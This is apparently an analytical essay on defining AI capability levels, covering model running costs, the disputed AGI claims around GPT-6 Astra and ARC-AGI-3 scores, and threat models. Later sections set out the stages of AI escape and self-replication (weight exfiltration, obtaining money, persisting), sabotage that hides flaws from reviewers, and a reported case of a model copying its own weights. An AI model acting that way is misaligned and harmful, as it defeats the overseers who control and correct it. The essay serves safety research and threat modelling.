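The $64.3 billion is the research firm Gartner's forecast of spending on AI models and platforms in 2026, cited in IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (2026). Even if all of it were spent on Astra, it would not pay for the smallest version of Amodei's country.

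The calculation is rough, and most of its errors make the estimated number of copies too low. List prices include the seller's profit, which a developer using its own model doesn't pay. Astra was also working on some of the hardest problems available, and one "copy" may be several models running at once, because Astra could hand work to subagents. In October 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the computing capacity companies are building could support more AI agents than the US has workers. Running that many would take much cheaper agents, many more chips, or both.

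Limits on how much work can run in parallel could delay runaway technological progress even with millions of virtual researchers, according to a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

### How fast the price is falling

If prices fall quickly, a condition on cost would delay reaching a level by only a few months. Estimates of how fast prices fall differ a lot, partly because they measure different things.

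Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year on difficult science questions and 11.7 on competition mathematics. On software engineering it fell by a factor of about 4.7 a year, but that estimate rests on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a price rise of about 50% to a 32-fold fall. On the science questions, prices fell by a factor of about 31 a year for the highest scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

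Over the same period, the cost of running the *best* available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, reaching the new best score costs ten times as much as reaching the old one did. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending.

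Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated a price index for the whole market in text and code models. With capability held constant, the list price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Other reasonable ways of handling the data give a fall of 29% to 59% a year. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Zhu's data can't show whether the price per completed task rose or fell, mainly because Artificial Analysis, which supplied the data on how many tokens each model uses, counted them only once, in the summer of 2026. Zhu has withdrawn an earlier result on this question.

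Zhu also reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. The estimate follows the cheapest way to reach that level at each moment, across all models and settings. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on that cheapest path, so the data can't be used to test the estimate.

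Suppose an AI can do an expert's job today, but at 50 times the expert's cost. Its cost would have to fall tenfold to come within TEDAI's limit of 5 times the expert's cost.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | 13 times | about 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fast end | 10 times | 1 year |
| Gundlach and colleagues, slow end | 5 times | about 17 months |
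| Zhu | 1.7 times | about 4½ years |

The faster estimates are probably the better guide for a threat model, because anyone with a goal will buy the cheapest model that works, not the market average. Zhu's index also measures tokens, so it would miss savings from models that need fewer tokens to finish a job. But the faster rates come from tasks that cheap models could already do or soon would be able to do, so they may not apply to a task that only the newest model can do.

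### Keeping cost out, or putting it in

The case for leaving cost out is that prices change for reasons unrelated to AI ability, such as a chip shortage or a price war. Even which of two tasks costs more can depend on the price list. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that this happens when one task requires more reading and the other more writing, because AI companies charge separately for the two. Suppose one task takes a million tokens of reading and 10,000 of writing, and another takes 100,000 of each. If reading costs $1 per million tokens and writing $5, the first task costs $1.05 and the second $0.60. If writing costs $15, the first costs $1.15 and the second $1.60.

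Leaving cost out also gives earlier warning. An ability usually appears first at a very high price, so people would have less time to prepare if the level were reached only after the price fell. Some dangers need only one success, and a government that wanted a single break-in or new pathogen might pay $220,000 for it, or much more.

One argument for including cost is that some dangers depend on how many copies of a model can run. A model that is too expensive to run widely cannot supply enough copies for a takeover, however clever each one is. An escaped AI has to earn enough to cover its running costs, which would be about $131,000 a year per copy at Astra's list prices. Even the sabotage scenario assumes that the company can afford to give AI a large share of its work. According to IMD, Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months after a coding tool spread among 5,000 of its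 engineers.

A reasonable compromise is for the definition to fix a generous budget per task and leave out the number of copies. The budget has to use prices from a stated date, for the same reason that Greenblatt compares his AIs with staff who have only the tools of January 2023. The number of copies doesn't belong in a description of the model, because it will differ between companies that own the same model. Anyone writing a takeover scenario can work it out separately for a particular company and its supply of chips.

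Whether a level needs to state a budget depends partly on how success rises with spending. Researchers could measure this by giving each new model the same problems with $30, $300, $3,000 and $30,000 to spend on each. Adamczewski and Bloom hope someone will do this for the Erdős problems. If models that fail a problem with $300 nearly always fail it with $30,000 too, two people with different budgets in mind will rarely disagree about what a model can do, and a level can safely leave cost out. If success keeps climbing as spending rises, they will mean different things by "can do X".

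The other useful measurement is the time between the first success at any price and the first success at roughly an expert's price. The cost condition would be a minor detail if that gap were a few months, but a gap of several years would require two separate levels. Measuring the gap requires monthly counts of the tokens models use on each task, as Zhu recommends, and published costs for each test, which Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to provide.

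## How to tell whether a level has been reached

Even when a level specifies its tasks, its budget and the people it compares AI with, people will still argue about whether a system has reached it. The biggest such argument so far began on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At the end of a press briefing that day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), one of them asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

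Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and his post mentioned 100,000 of them (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). He had made a similar announcement within the previous six months. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO* (Jacobs, 2026) quotes his answer, "I think it's now", and his caveat that Fridman had "said a billion" and "didn't say forever". Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

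OpenAI's leaders gave different answers. About a week before the briefing, Sam Altman said that the company was not quite at AGI but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it had come 80% of the way. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Brockman had put himself at "70 to 80% there" earlier in 2026. They may have had different opinions of Astra or meant different things by "AGI", and without a definition, readers can't tell which.

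### One model, two scores

Both sides of the argument relied on a test called ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize foundation. The test puts an AI into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the AI has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. To set the human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

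*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports the model's results under two harnesses, at six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The main difference between the harnesses is what the model retains between requests. Under the Standard harness, Astra retains only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

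OpenAI had already complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

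Astra's results fit that explanation. With its memory, it scored almost as well with no reasoning as with the most. Without its memory, the amount of reasoning made a large difference, but more reasoning didn't always raise the score. Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. The best Adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, at $18,817 against $26,098.

### Which score counts

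ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Adapter to see what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. Many reports, including one by The Next Web, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with the Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison to 62.7% against 7.8%, both with the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement.

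ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness. The harness allows notes, and a generally intelligent system ought to be able to write notes good enough to work from. This is a reply to the objection that a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would play badly too.

A threat model usually needs the higher of a model's scores, as it does with DALL-E 2, whose users rarely bring out its best work. A low score with generic software is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. According to The Next Web, a harness (the software around a model) built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. However, a harness can do part of the work itself, so the score reflects the model and the software together. ARC Prize interprets Astra's results in a third harness, PRO-LONG, this way. In that harness, Astra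 could run code, and it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict where guards would move, tools that the human testers did not have.

The human standard also needs careful interpretation. People can solve all the games, but the score also penalises wasted actions, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. If that is right, Astra may have beaten the average tester even under the Standard harness, where it scored 62.7%. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI gave its estimate alongside results on the public games, while Astra's score comes from a semi-private set. Under the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

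### Why ARC Prize would not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games test only a small part of that ability because they have fixed rules and definite goals. When it launched the test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In September it declined to claim that AGI had been reached, consistent with that warning. It did admit that it had been wrong to expect AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even on games that AI could solve.

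The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compares Astra with many proposals, the oldest of which is Turing's imitation game. Others include the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers cannot explain by its design, and Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether a machine can do the jobs people do for pay. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

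The scores the Society collected are uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra had only formalised and checked it.

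The Society's comparison helps show which evidence is missing, but it isn't enough to determine whether a level has been reached. Someone must also decide how many tests a system must pass and which ones matter most.

### Marcus's ten tasks

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, agreed on such a rule with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They made a bet based on ten very different tasks, and success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that as far as he knew no AI had managed any of them. Diario TI reported that by 6 September he thought Astra might manage one or two.

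He called the model impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. But he said nobody yet knew how robust that ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts got to try Astra early and sceptics did not. He was harsher about Huang, and in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* he calls the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

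Marcus's question about robustness was fair, though he had little evidence about it on launch day and called his comments very tentative. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made a prediction that is easier to test. He told Information Age he was confident there were trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't.

The earlier exchange over Claude Opus 4.5 went better because Dean Ball relied on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, and Cotra could answer with a counterexample, the unprofitable vending machine. Huxiu describes a similar failure, in which an AI running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without thinking, and lost $62,000 in four months. Mollick also defined AGI before he judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, so a reader can at least dispute his verdict.

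### The same question inside a company

Anthropic had a written definition but still had trouble deciding whether its own research had crossed the threshold. It at first found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR reviewed the automated-research part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticized the staff survey behind it. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is a reason to distrust such surveys. METR also pointed out that research can speed up greatly before full automation, so evidence that people were still essential would not show that the pace was normal.

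Each word in "sustained AI-caused doubling" can be disputed. If AI accounts for 80% of the gain in METR's October estimate of 1.9 times, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25 times, which is inside METR's confidence interval. Two people could therefore accept all of METR's numbers and disagree about whether the threshold has been reached, because one counts only AI's share of the gain.

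Requiring a speedup to be "sustained" delays its detection. Suppose a company's pace stayed normal for eight months and then rose to 2.5 times normal for four. Its average for the year would be only 1.5 times normal, so a yearly measurement would miss a speedup that had already lasted four months. A shorter period would show the jump sooner but would also mistake more lucky runs for real changes. Anthropic's threshold partly addresses the delay by also counting a doubling that the company expects.

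### What happened when money depended on the answer

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a clause about AGI, which according to Huxiu dates back to Microsoft's first investment in 2019. The contract never clearly defined AGI, but it let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to later technology by declaring that AGI had been reached, and OpenAI stood to gain from that declaration.

Later versions each addressed one fault. Accountants could check the profit figure of 2023, and the independent panel of October 2025 took the final decision away from OpenAI. Around that time, according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*, Altman said that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and that "okay, fine, we built AGIs". His remark evidently didn't count as declaring AGI, because in February 2026 the two companies said jointly that the contract's definition of AGI and the process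 for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged.

In April, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI trigger with dates. Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 and the revenue share to 2030, whatever OpenAI builds. The change may have had many commercial reasons, and Huxiu declines to infer a motive. Still, two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake chose not to rely on the term. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, no payment depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

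### Moving goalposts

Both sides accuse each other of moving the goalposts, which can mean two different things. A critic may reject a test because a system passed it without having the ability the test was supposed to indicate, as happened with chess. Or a critic may accept the test but then require a different ability, for example by asking that a model learn as fast as an ordinary person and, once it does, asking for original scientific discoveries.

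A critic can legitimately reject a test by pointing to something the system still can't do that anyone with the real ability could. Walsh's eight-year-old would be evidence of that kind. A critic can legitimately change the ability only if they admit that the system has met the old standard. Metaculus did something close to this when it renamed the level in its older question "weakly general" and left the criteria unchanged, so forecasts made under the old name still mean the same thing.

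A critic can also reasonably treat failure on a test as strong evidence against AGI and success as weak evidence for it. Suppose a real AGI would pass a test 95% of the time and a lesser system would pass it 30% of the time. Someone who gave a model a 20% chance of being AGI should lower that to about 2% if it fails and raise it to about 44% if it passes. So ARC Prize can consistently say that a low score rules AGI out and that a perfect score doesn't prove it. But a critic can't cite the failures of earlier models as evidence and then treat a later model's success as irrelevant.

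Marcus is harder to judge. Forrester accuses him of helping Hendrycks and colleagues develop a definition of AGI and then turning to his own ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The dates partly clear him, because the bet came before both that definition and Astra. But he does have two standards, and he cited the harder one. The Hendrycks definition would have suited a dispute about human-level AI better, particularly as GPT-5 already had a published score on it.

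ARC Prize may later face the same complaint, because it is considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Untrained members of the public can solve its current games, but most people have never done innovative research. A future model that failed one of the new tests might still match an ordinary person, so a failure would be weak evidence of a gap between AI and people in general.

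People also loosen definitions. Huang counted a company that might last only briefly, because Fridman had not said how long it must survive. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about questioning panellists who expected AGI by 2030 and also expected it to add jobs. The moderator had defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. The panellists replied that we kind of have AGI already and that people keep moving the goalposts, although they themselves had abandoned the moderator's definition.

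*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) argues that recent claims of AGI depend on this kind of weakening. It says "AGI" originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and cites Legg and Hutter's 2007 formal definition of intelligence. The paper is right that a high benchmark score is a much smaller achievement, but there was never one agreed original standard. Gubrud's earlier definition was based on the human brain, and Legg now uses "AGI" for about the Competent level. Nobody can apply the formal measure literally, so returning to it would not settle whether Astra qualifies as AGI.

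Some disagreement is about which people to compare a system with. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He meant this as a limitation, but a system that could do *everything* one expert can, only faster, would satisfy many definitions of AGI. We can't tell from his remark whether Astra comes close to that.

### Settling it in advance

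In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman admired Turing for noticing that "intelligent" was not well defined and replacing it with a test that people could run. Anyone who plans to announce a level could likewise start by publishing the tasks and the pass mark before the model exists. They should also state what would show that the test was a poor one, such as a model that passes it but fails a named set of tasks that most adults can do. Critics could then reject a bad test later without seeming to make up a reason.

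The test's rules should specify the harness and the budget. Reporting one score for a common harness and another for the developer's best harness, as ARC Prize now does, would have prevented much of September's confusion. The rules should also specify which score to use. An announcement that a model is AGI could reasonably use the common-harness score, while a decision about safeguards should use the higher score.

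Results need a fixed record too. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found five altered figures. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a published figure, which would take almost no effort.

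Judges are harder to arrange because the people who know a model best usually work for its developer or a rival. Each side could name one judge in advance, and those two could choose a third. Giving everyone access at the same time would answer Marcus's complaint about early access. Where possible, the evidence should not depend on the judges' opinion. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems. The mathematician who maintains the list replied that the model had only found solutions in existing papers, and OpenAI deleted the post. When the company announced ten new results the following August, it published proofs that a computer could check step by step.

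Few abilities come with proofs like that, so the parties also have to agree what to do when the evidence is unclear. Someone who tells investors that AGI has arrived should have to show it. A company should add safeguards when it can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The same evidence could then be enough to treat a model as having reached a level when deciding on safeguards, but not enough to announce that it has.

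## Which levels fit which threat models

A capability level helps a threat model only if it describes the ability the scenario depends on. For example, even if OpenAI had proved in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, someone worried about sabotage would still not have known whether the model could insert a flaw without a reviewer noticing.

Three of the four tests of a clean reference point have the same result for every scenario: whether someone defined the level in advance, whether an outsider can check it, and whether it stays steady when facts unrelated to ability change. The fourth, whether the threat model's own argument uses the level, depends on the scenario, so it takes up the last five columns below. The ratings are judgments about how well the words fit, not estimates of how capable an AI would have to be.

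| Vocabulary | Defined in advance | Outsider can check | Steady | Sabotage | Escape | Self-feeding research | Takeover | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI ladders | partly | no | partly | partly | no | no | partly | no |
| Transformative AI | partly | only afterwards | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Greenblatt's levels (3x AI to TEDAI) | yes | partly | partly | partly | no | partly | partly | no |
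| Research automation (parity, full automation) | yes | no | partly | partly | no | yes | no | no |
| Share of work AI leads | yes | no | no | yes | no | partly | no | no |
| Time horizon | yes | yes, to about 16 hours | partly | partly | partly | partly | no | no |
| Forms of superintelligence | partly | partly | partly | partly | no | no | yes | no |
| Lists of specific abilities | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly | partly |
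| Self-sufficient AI | yes | partly | no | no | no | no | partly | yes |

The time horizon is the easiest level for outsiders to check, but it is at best a partial fit for any of the scenarios. Lists of specific abilities fit every scenario at least partly, mainly because anyone can write a new list for a new danger. This flexibility is also a weakness, since two lists may have nothing in common.

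### Sabotage inside a developer

An AI can sabotage only the work it is allowed to do, so the share of a company's work that AI leads fits this threat model better than any general capability level. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But by Anthropic's own index, Claude led only 26% of the company's research and development in August. The lower figure is a better guide to how many chances a saboteur would have, because work that Claude leads starts from a high-level request, whereas a person may direct every step of a program that Claude writes. A figure for safety testing alone would be better still, because Claude could lead 26% of the work overall while leading almost none of the safety tests or most of them.

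The share also depends on what the company permits. That is a flaw in a measure of ability, but in this scenario looser rules give the AI more opportunities. The more serious flaw is that the share doesn't measure whether the AI can hide what it does, so a threat model also needs a level for that specific ability, such as Google DeepMind's stealth level.

### Escape and copying

Escape takes several abilities at once, and an AI that lacks one of them may get nowhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests them separately. AISI's *RepliBench* divides the task of spreading across the internet into four abilities:

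1. getting a copy of its own weights out of a controlled environment;
2. obtaining money or computing power to run new copies;
3. installing itself on new machines;
4. persisting, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

AISI wrote 20 evaluations for these and tried seven leading models on them in spring 2025. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, but all failed the test of getting past an identity check.

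AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, follows 11 of the evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages of obtaining computing power and money, and worse at installing and keeping copies. AISI thought they would probably fail in real conditions, where an AI has to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing.

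One average would mislead here, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an AI must pass all four stages and has a 60% chance at each. If the stages are independent, it succeeds about 13% of the time, or about 66% if its chance at each stage is 90%. If the same weakness causes failures at several stages, the chance of passing all four is higher than these figures, because an AI that passes one stage is more likely to pass the rest.

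AISI claims that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but not that a model that passes them all can. The list is therefore better for ruling out autonomous replication than for showing that it is possible.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also assesses each necessary ability separately. In February it judged that AI agents could not operate alone for long enough, because they lost track of their progress and failed to adapt to surprises. It said researchers had seen persistence only in certain laboratory settings. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers when it had the chance. The judgment about long operation is already out of date, since OpenAI's agents kept up an attack on Hugging Face for several days in July. But those agents ran on their developer's computers, so the attack doesn't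 show that they could have paid for their own.

In October Anthropic published experiments with small models, which are easier to move around. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves but struggled with the full sequence. The openly available model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it, though only in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic warned that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

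Outside experts disagreed about how much this showed. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the possibility after the summer's incidents, but not to treat it as a prediction. Both could accept the same list of steps and still disagree about how well the simplified tests represent a real network.

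Even a specific list can be ambiguous, because people use "self-replication" for different things. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. In one of its experiments, agents do this while carrying out their assigned job of balancing the load on a service. An AI could meet that definition on machines its owner provides and still be unable to steal its weights or earn money. The *Trends Report* definition requires that nobody explicitly prompted the AI to copy itself, so it is partly about what the AI is inclined to do.

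AISI's blog had no newer results from the replication tests as of 26 October 2026, so the public scores are more than a year old.

### AI research that feeds on itself

Automation milestones fit this scenario best because the argument for it depends on them. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) make a four-step argument about what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research and the supply of computer chips stopped growing.

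1. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company could therefore use its training chips to run a huge number of AI researchers. Eth and Davidson expect these to do as much thinking as millions of top human researchers.
2. Those researchers improve AI software, so the same chips can run more copies, or better ones.
3. The larger or better workforce makes the next improvement sooner.
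4. Meanwhile, the easy improvements run out, and each doubling of software takes more research than the last.

If software doubles, so does the amount of research the AIs can do. Progress therefore speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if it takes more. Eth and Davidson measure this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

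| *r* | Days taken by each of the first five doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

Even the slowing case gives about a 30-fold improvement in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the recent yearly pace, including the gains from growing hardware. So full automation could be dangerous even without an explosion.

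Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from historical data. For image recognition, researchers at Epoch AI compared gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements that this measure misses, Eth and Davidson put *r* at roughly 1 to 4. They then consider two obstacles.

The first is computing power for experiments. Past software gains came while researchers were getting more chips every year, and each new scale may have offered its own easy discoveries. With a fixed number of chips, those discoveries would run out. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing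 power. AI researchers could also work on methods that need few chips, such as better harnesses. Eth and Davidson still lower their estimate of *r* to between 0.5 and 2.

As a rough check, multiplying a range of 1 to 4 by the labour exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's later formula gives 0.55 to 2.2, which is close to their range. But his lowest plausible exponent, 0.3, would give 0.3 to 1.2, which is mostly below 1. Whether the loop runs away could therefore depend on an exponent that nobody has measured well.

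The second obstacle is training time. A new model can take months to train, however quickly AI researchers think of improvements. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use some of the gains in efficiency to shorten each run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight months. Companies couldn't also use those same gains to make models more capable, so progress would accelerate less quickly. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the period from the first fully automated research to superhuman AI one to three times as long.

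Eth and Davidson put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60%, if chips stay fixed and people don't intervene. They hesitated to give the figure because they didn't want readers to anchor on it.

The argument depends on full automation because that is when the size of the research workforce starts to depend on the software alone. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, likewise uses "recursive self-improvement" for the stage where no human intervention is needed. Parity, the point where losing the AI would hurt research more than losing the people, comes earlier and isn't enough, because human work could still delay everything else.

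But progress could speed up a great deal before full automation. If AI did 95% of the tasks, people could focus on the other 5%, which would get 20 times as much human effort. Running costs also matter. Eth and Davidson note that the first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. A threat model that uses this milestone should therefore state what the AI costs to run, and give *r* as a separate assumption.

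### Rapid takeover

The three forms of superintelligence (speed, numbers and quality) fit the takeover scenario best, because each calls for a different defence. "Superintelligence" alone doesn't specify which form is meant, while Amodei's "country of geniuses" specifies both speed and numbers, which are also easier to check than quality.

A takeover scenario has to describe the defenders' AI as well as the attacker, because the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides. A million copies of a model might overwhelm a government that has no AI of its own but be manageable for one with a comparable model. The capability level a takeover requires therefore varies with the defenders' AI, so more precise terms for the attacker's ability won't be enough.

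### Extinction

Self-sufficiency fits the extinction scenario when the AI wants to outlast the people it kills, but it is hard to tell exactly when AI has reached that level. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots are everywhere and AI does most of the research, but people still do odd jobs and nobody can tell how replaceable they are.

An AI that didn't care about surviving, or a person using an AI to kill everyone, would not need self-sufficiency. The closest published levels are the companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but those concern disasters far smaller than extinction. None of the vocabularies has a level for the ability to reach every human population.

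### The sabotage prerequisite in nine vocabularies

The sabotage scenario requires that the company relies on AI agents for important work and that the agents can plant flaws without reviewers noticing. The table restates these requirements in each vocabulary. Its numbers and levels are examples, not estimates of what sabotage would take.

| Vocabulary | "Sabotage becomes possible when..." | What the sentence leaves out |
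|---|---|---|
| AGI ladder | the company has Expert AGI | whether coding and concealment are among the tasks it does well, and whether anyone uses it |
| Transformative AI | AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did | any link to code or reviewers |
| Greenblatt's levels | AI helps as much as staff working three times as fast | whether people watch each step or leave the AI alone |
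| Research automation | AI research reaches parity | the sabotage that could happen earlier, and how much people still check |
| Share of work AI leads | AI leads a quarter of the company's research | which quarter, and whether reviewers would notice a flaw |
| Time horizon | the AI finishes 16-hour software tasks half the time | deception, and the cost to the AI of getting caught |
| Forms of superintelligence | the AI is vastly smarter than its reviewers | reviewers who miss flaws because they are busy or the code is long |
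| Specific ability | the AI can get around basic oversight | whether it has any important work to spoil |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI could carry on without people | everything the scenario depends on |

Most of these sentences cover either the AI's opportunity or its skill at hiding. A usable version needs both, such as "AI leads a quarter of the company's safety testing, and the company's normal checks miss one in five of the flaws that testers tell the AI to plant." The second half uses the sabotage test that Chan and colleagues propose. It describes the company's reviewers as well as the AI, so the company could make it false by hiring better reviewers.

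The combined sentence still leaves out motive, which is a separate part of the threat model. AISI has tested for motive by simulating a model at work inside an AI company and seeing whether it sabotages safety research unprompted. In spring 2026, AISI ran these tests on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and on two earlier Claude models. The tests measure inclination, so a model that never sabotages anything in them may still be very good at sabotage when told to try.

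### Where "AGI" and "transformative AI" still help

The two best-known terms do badly in the table, but they still have uses. "Transformative AI" works well for a foundation deciding whether to spend money on AI risk over the next 20 years. The foundation mainly needs to know whether something enormous is likely to happen. It doesn't have to know whether hacking or research will be automated first, and an error of a few years probably won't change its decision.

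It may suit public debate too, because most people can picture an industrial revolution more easily than a 90th percentile. Cotra complains that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people lose interest, and that different people take them to mean very different things. She thinks the most reliable way to describe an extreme ability is to illustrate in detail the consequences that made it worth forecasting.

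"AGI" is useful as a familiar name for a question with published criteria, such as the Metaculus questions, which let readers follow how opinion changes from year to year. The term becomes a problem when a writer drops the criteria, or when a company's safety rules depend on the term.

### When people lose influence slowly

Some people worry more about a gradual handover of power to AI than about a seizure of power. Companies and governments might give AI one decision after another because the AI is cheaper or better, until what people want hardly affects what happens. No capability level marks the point at which this becomes possible, because people choose which decisions to hand over and might give a mediocre AI the job if it costs almost nothing.

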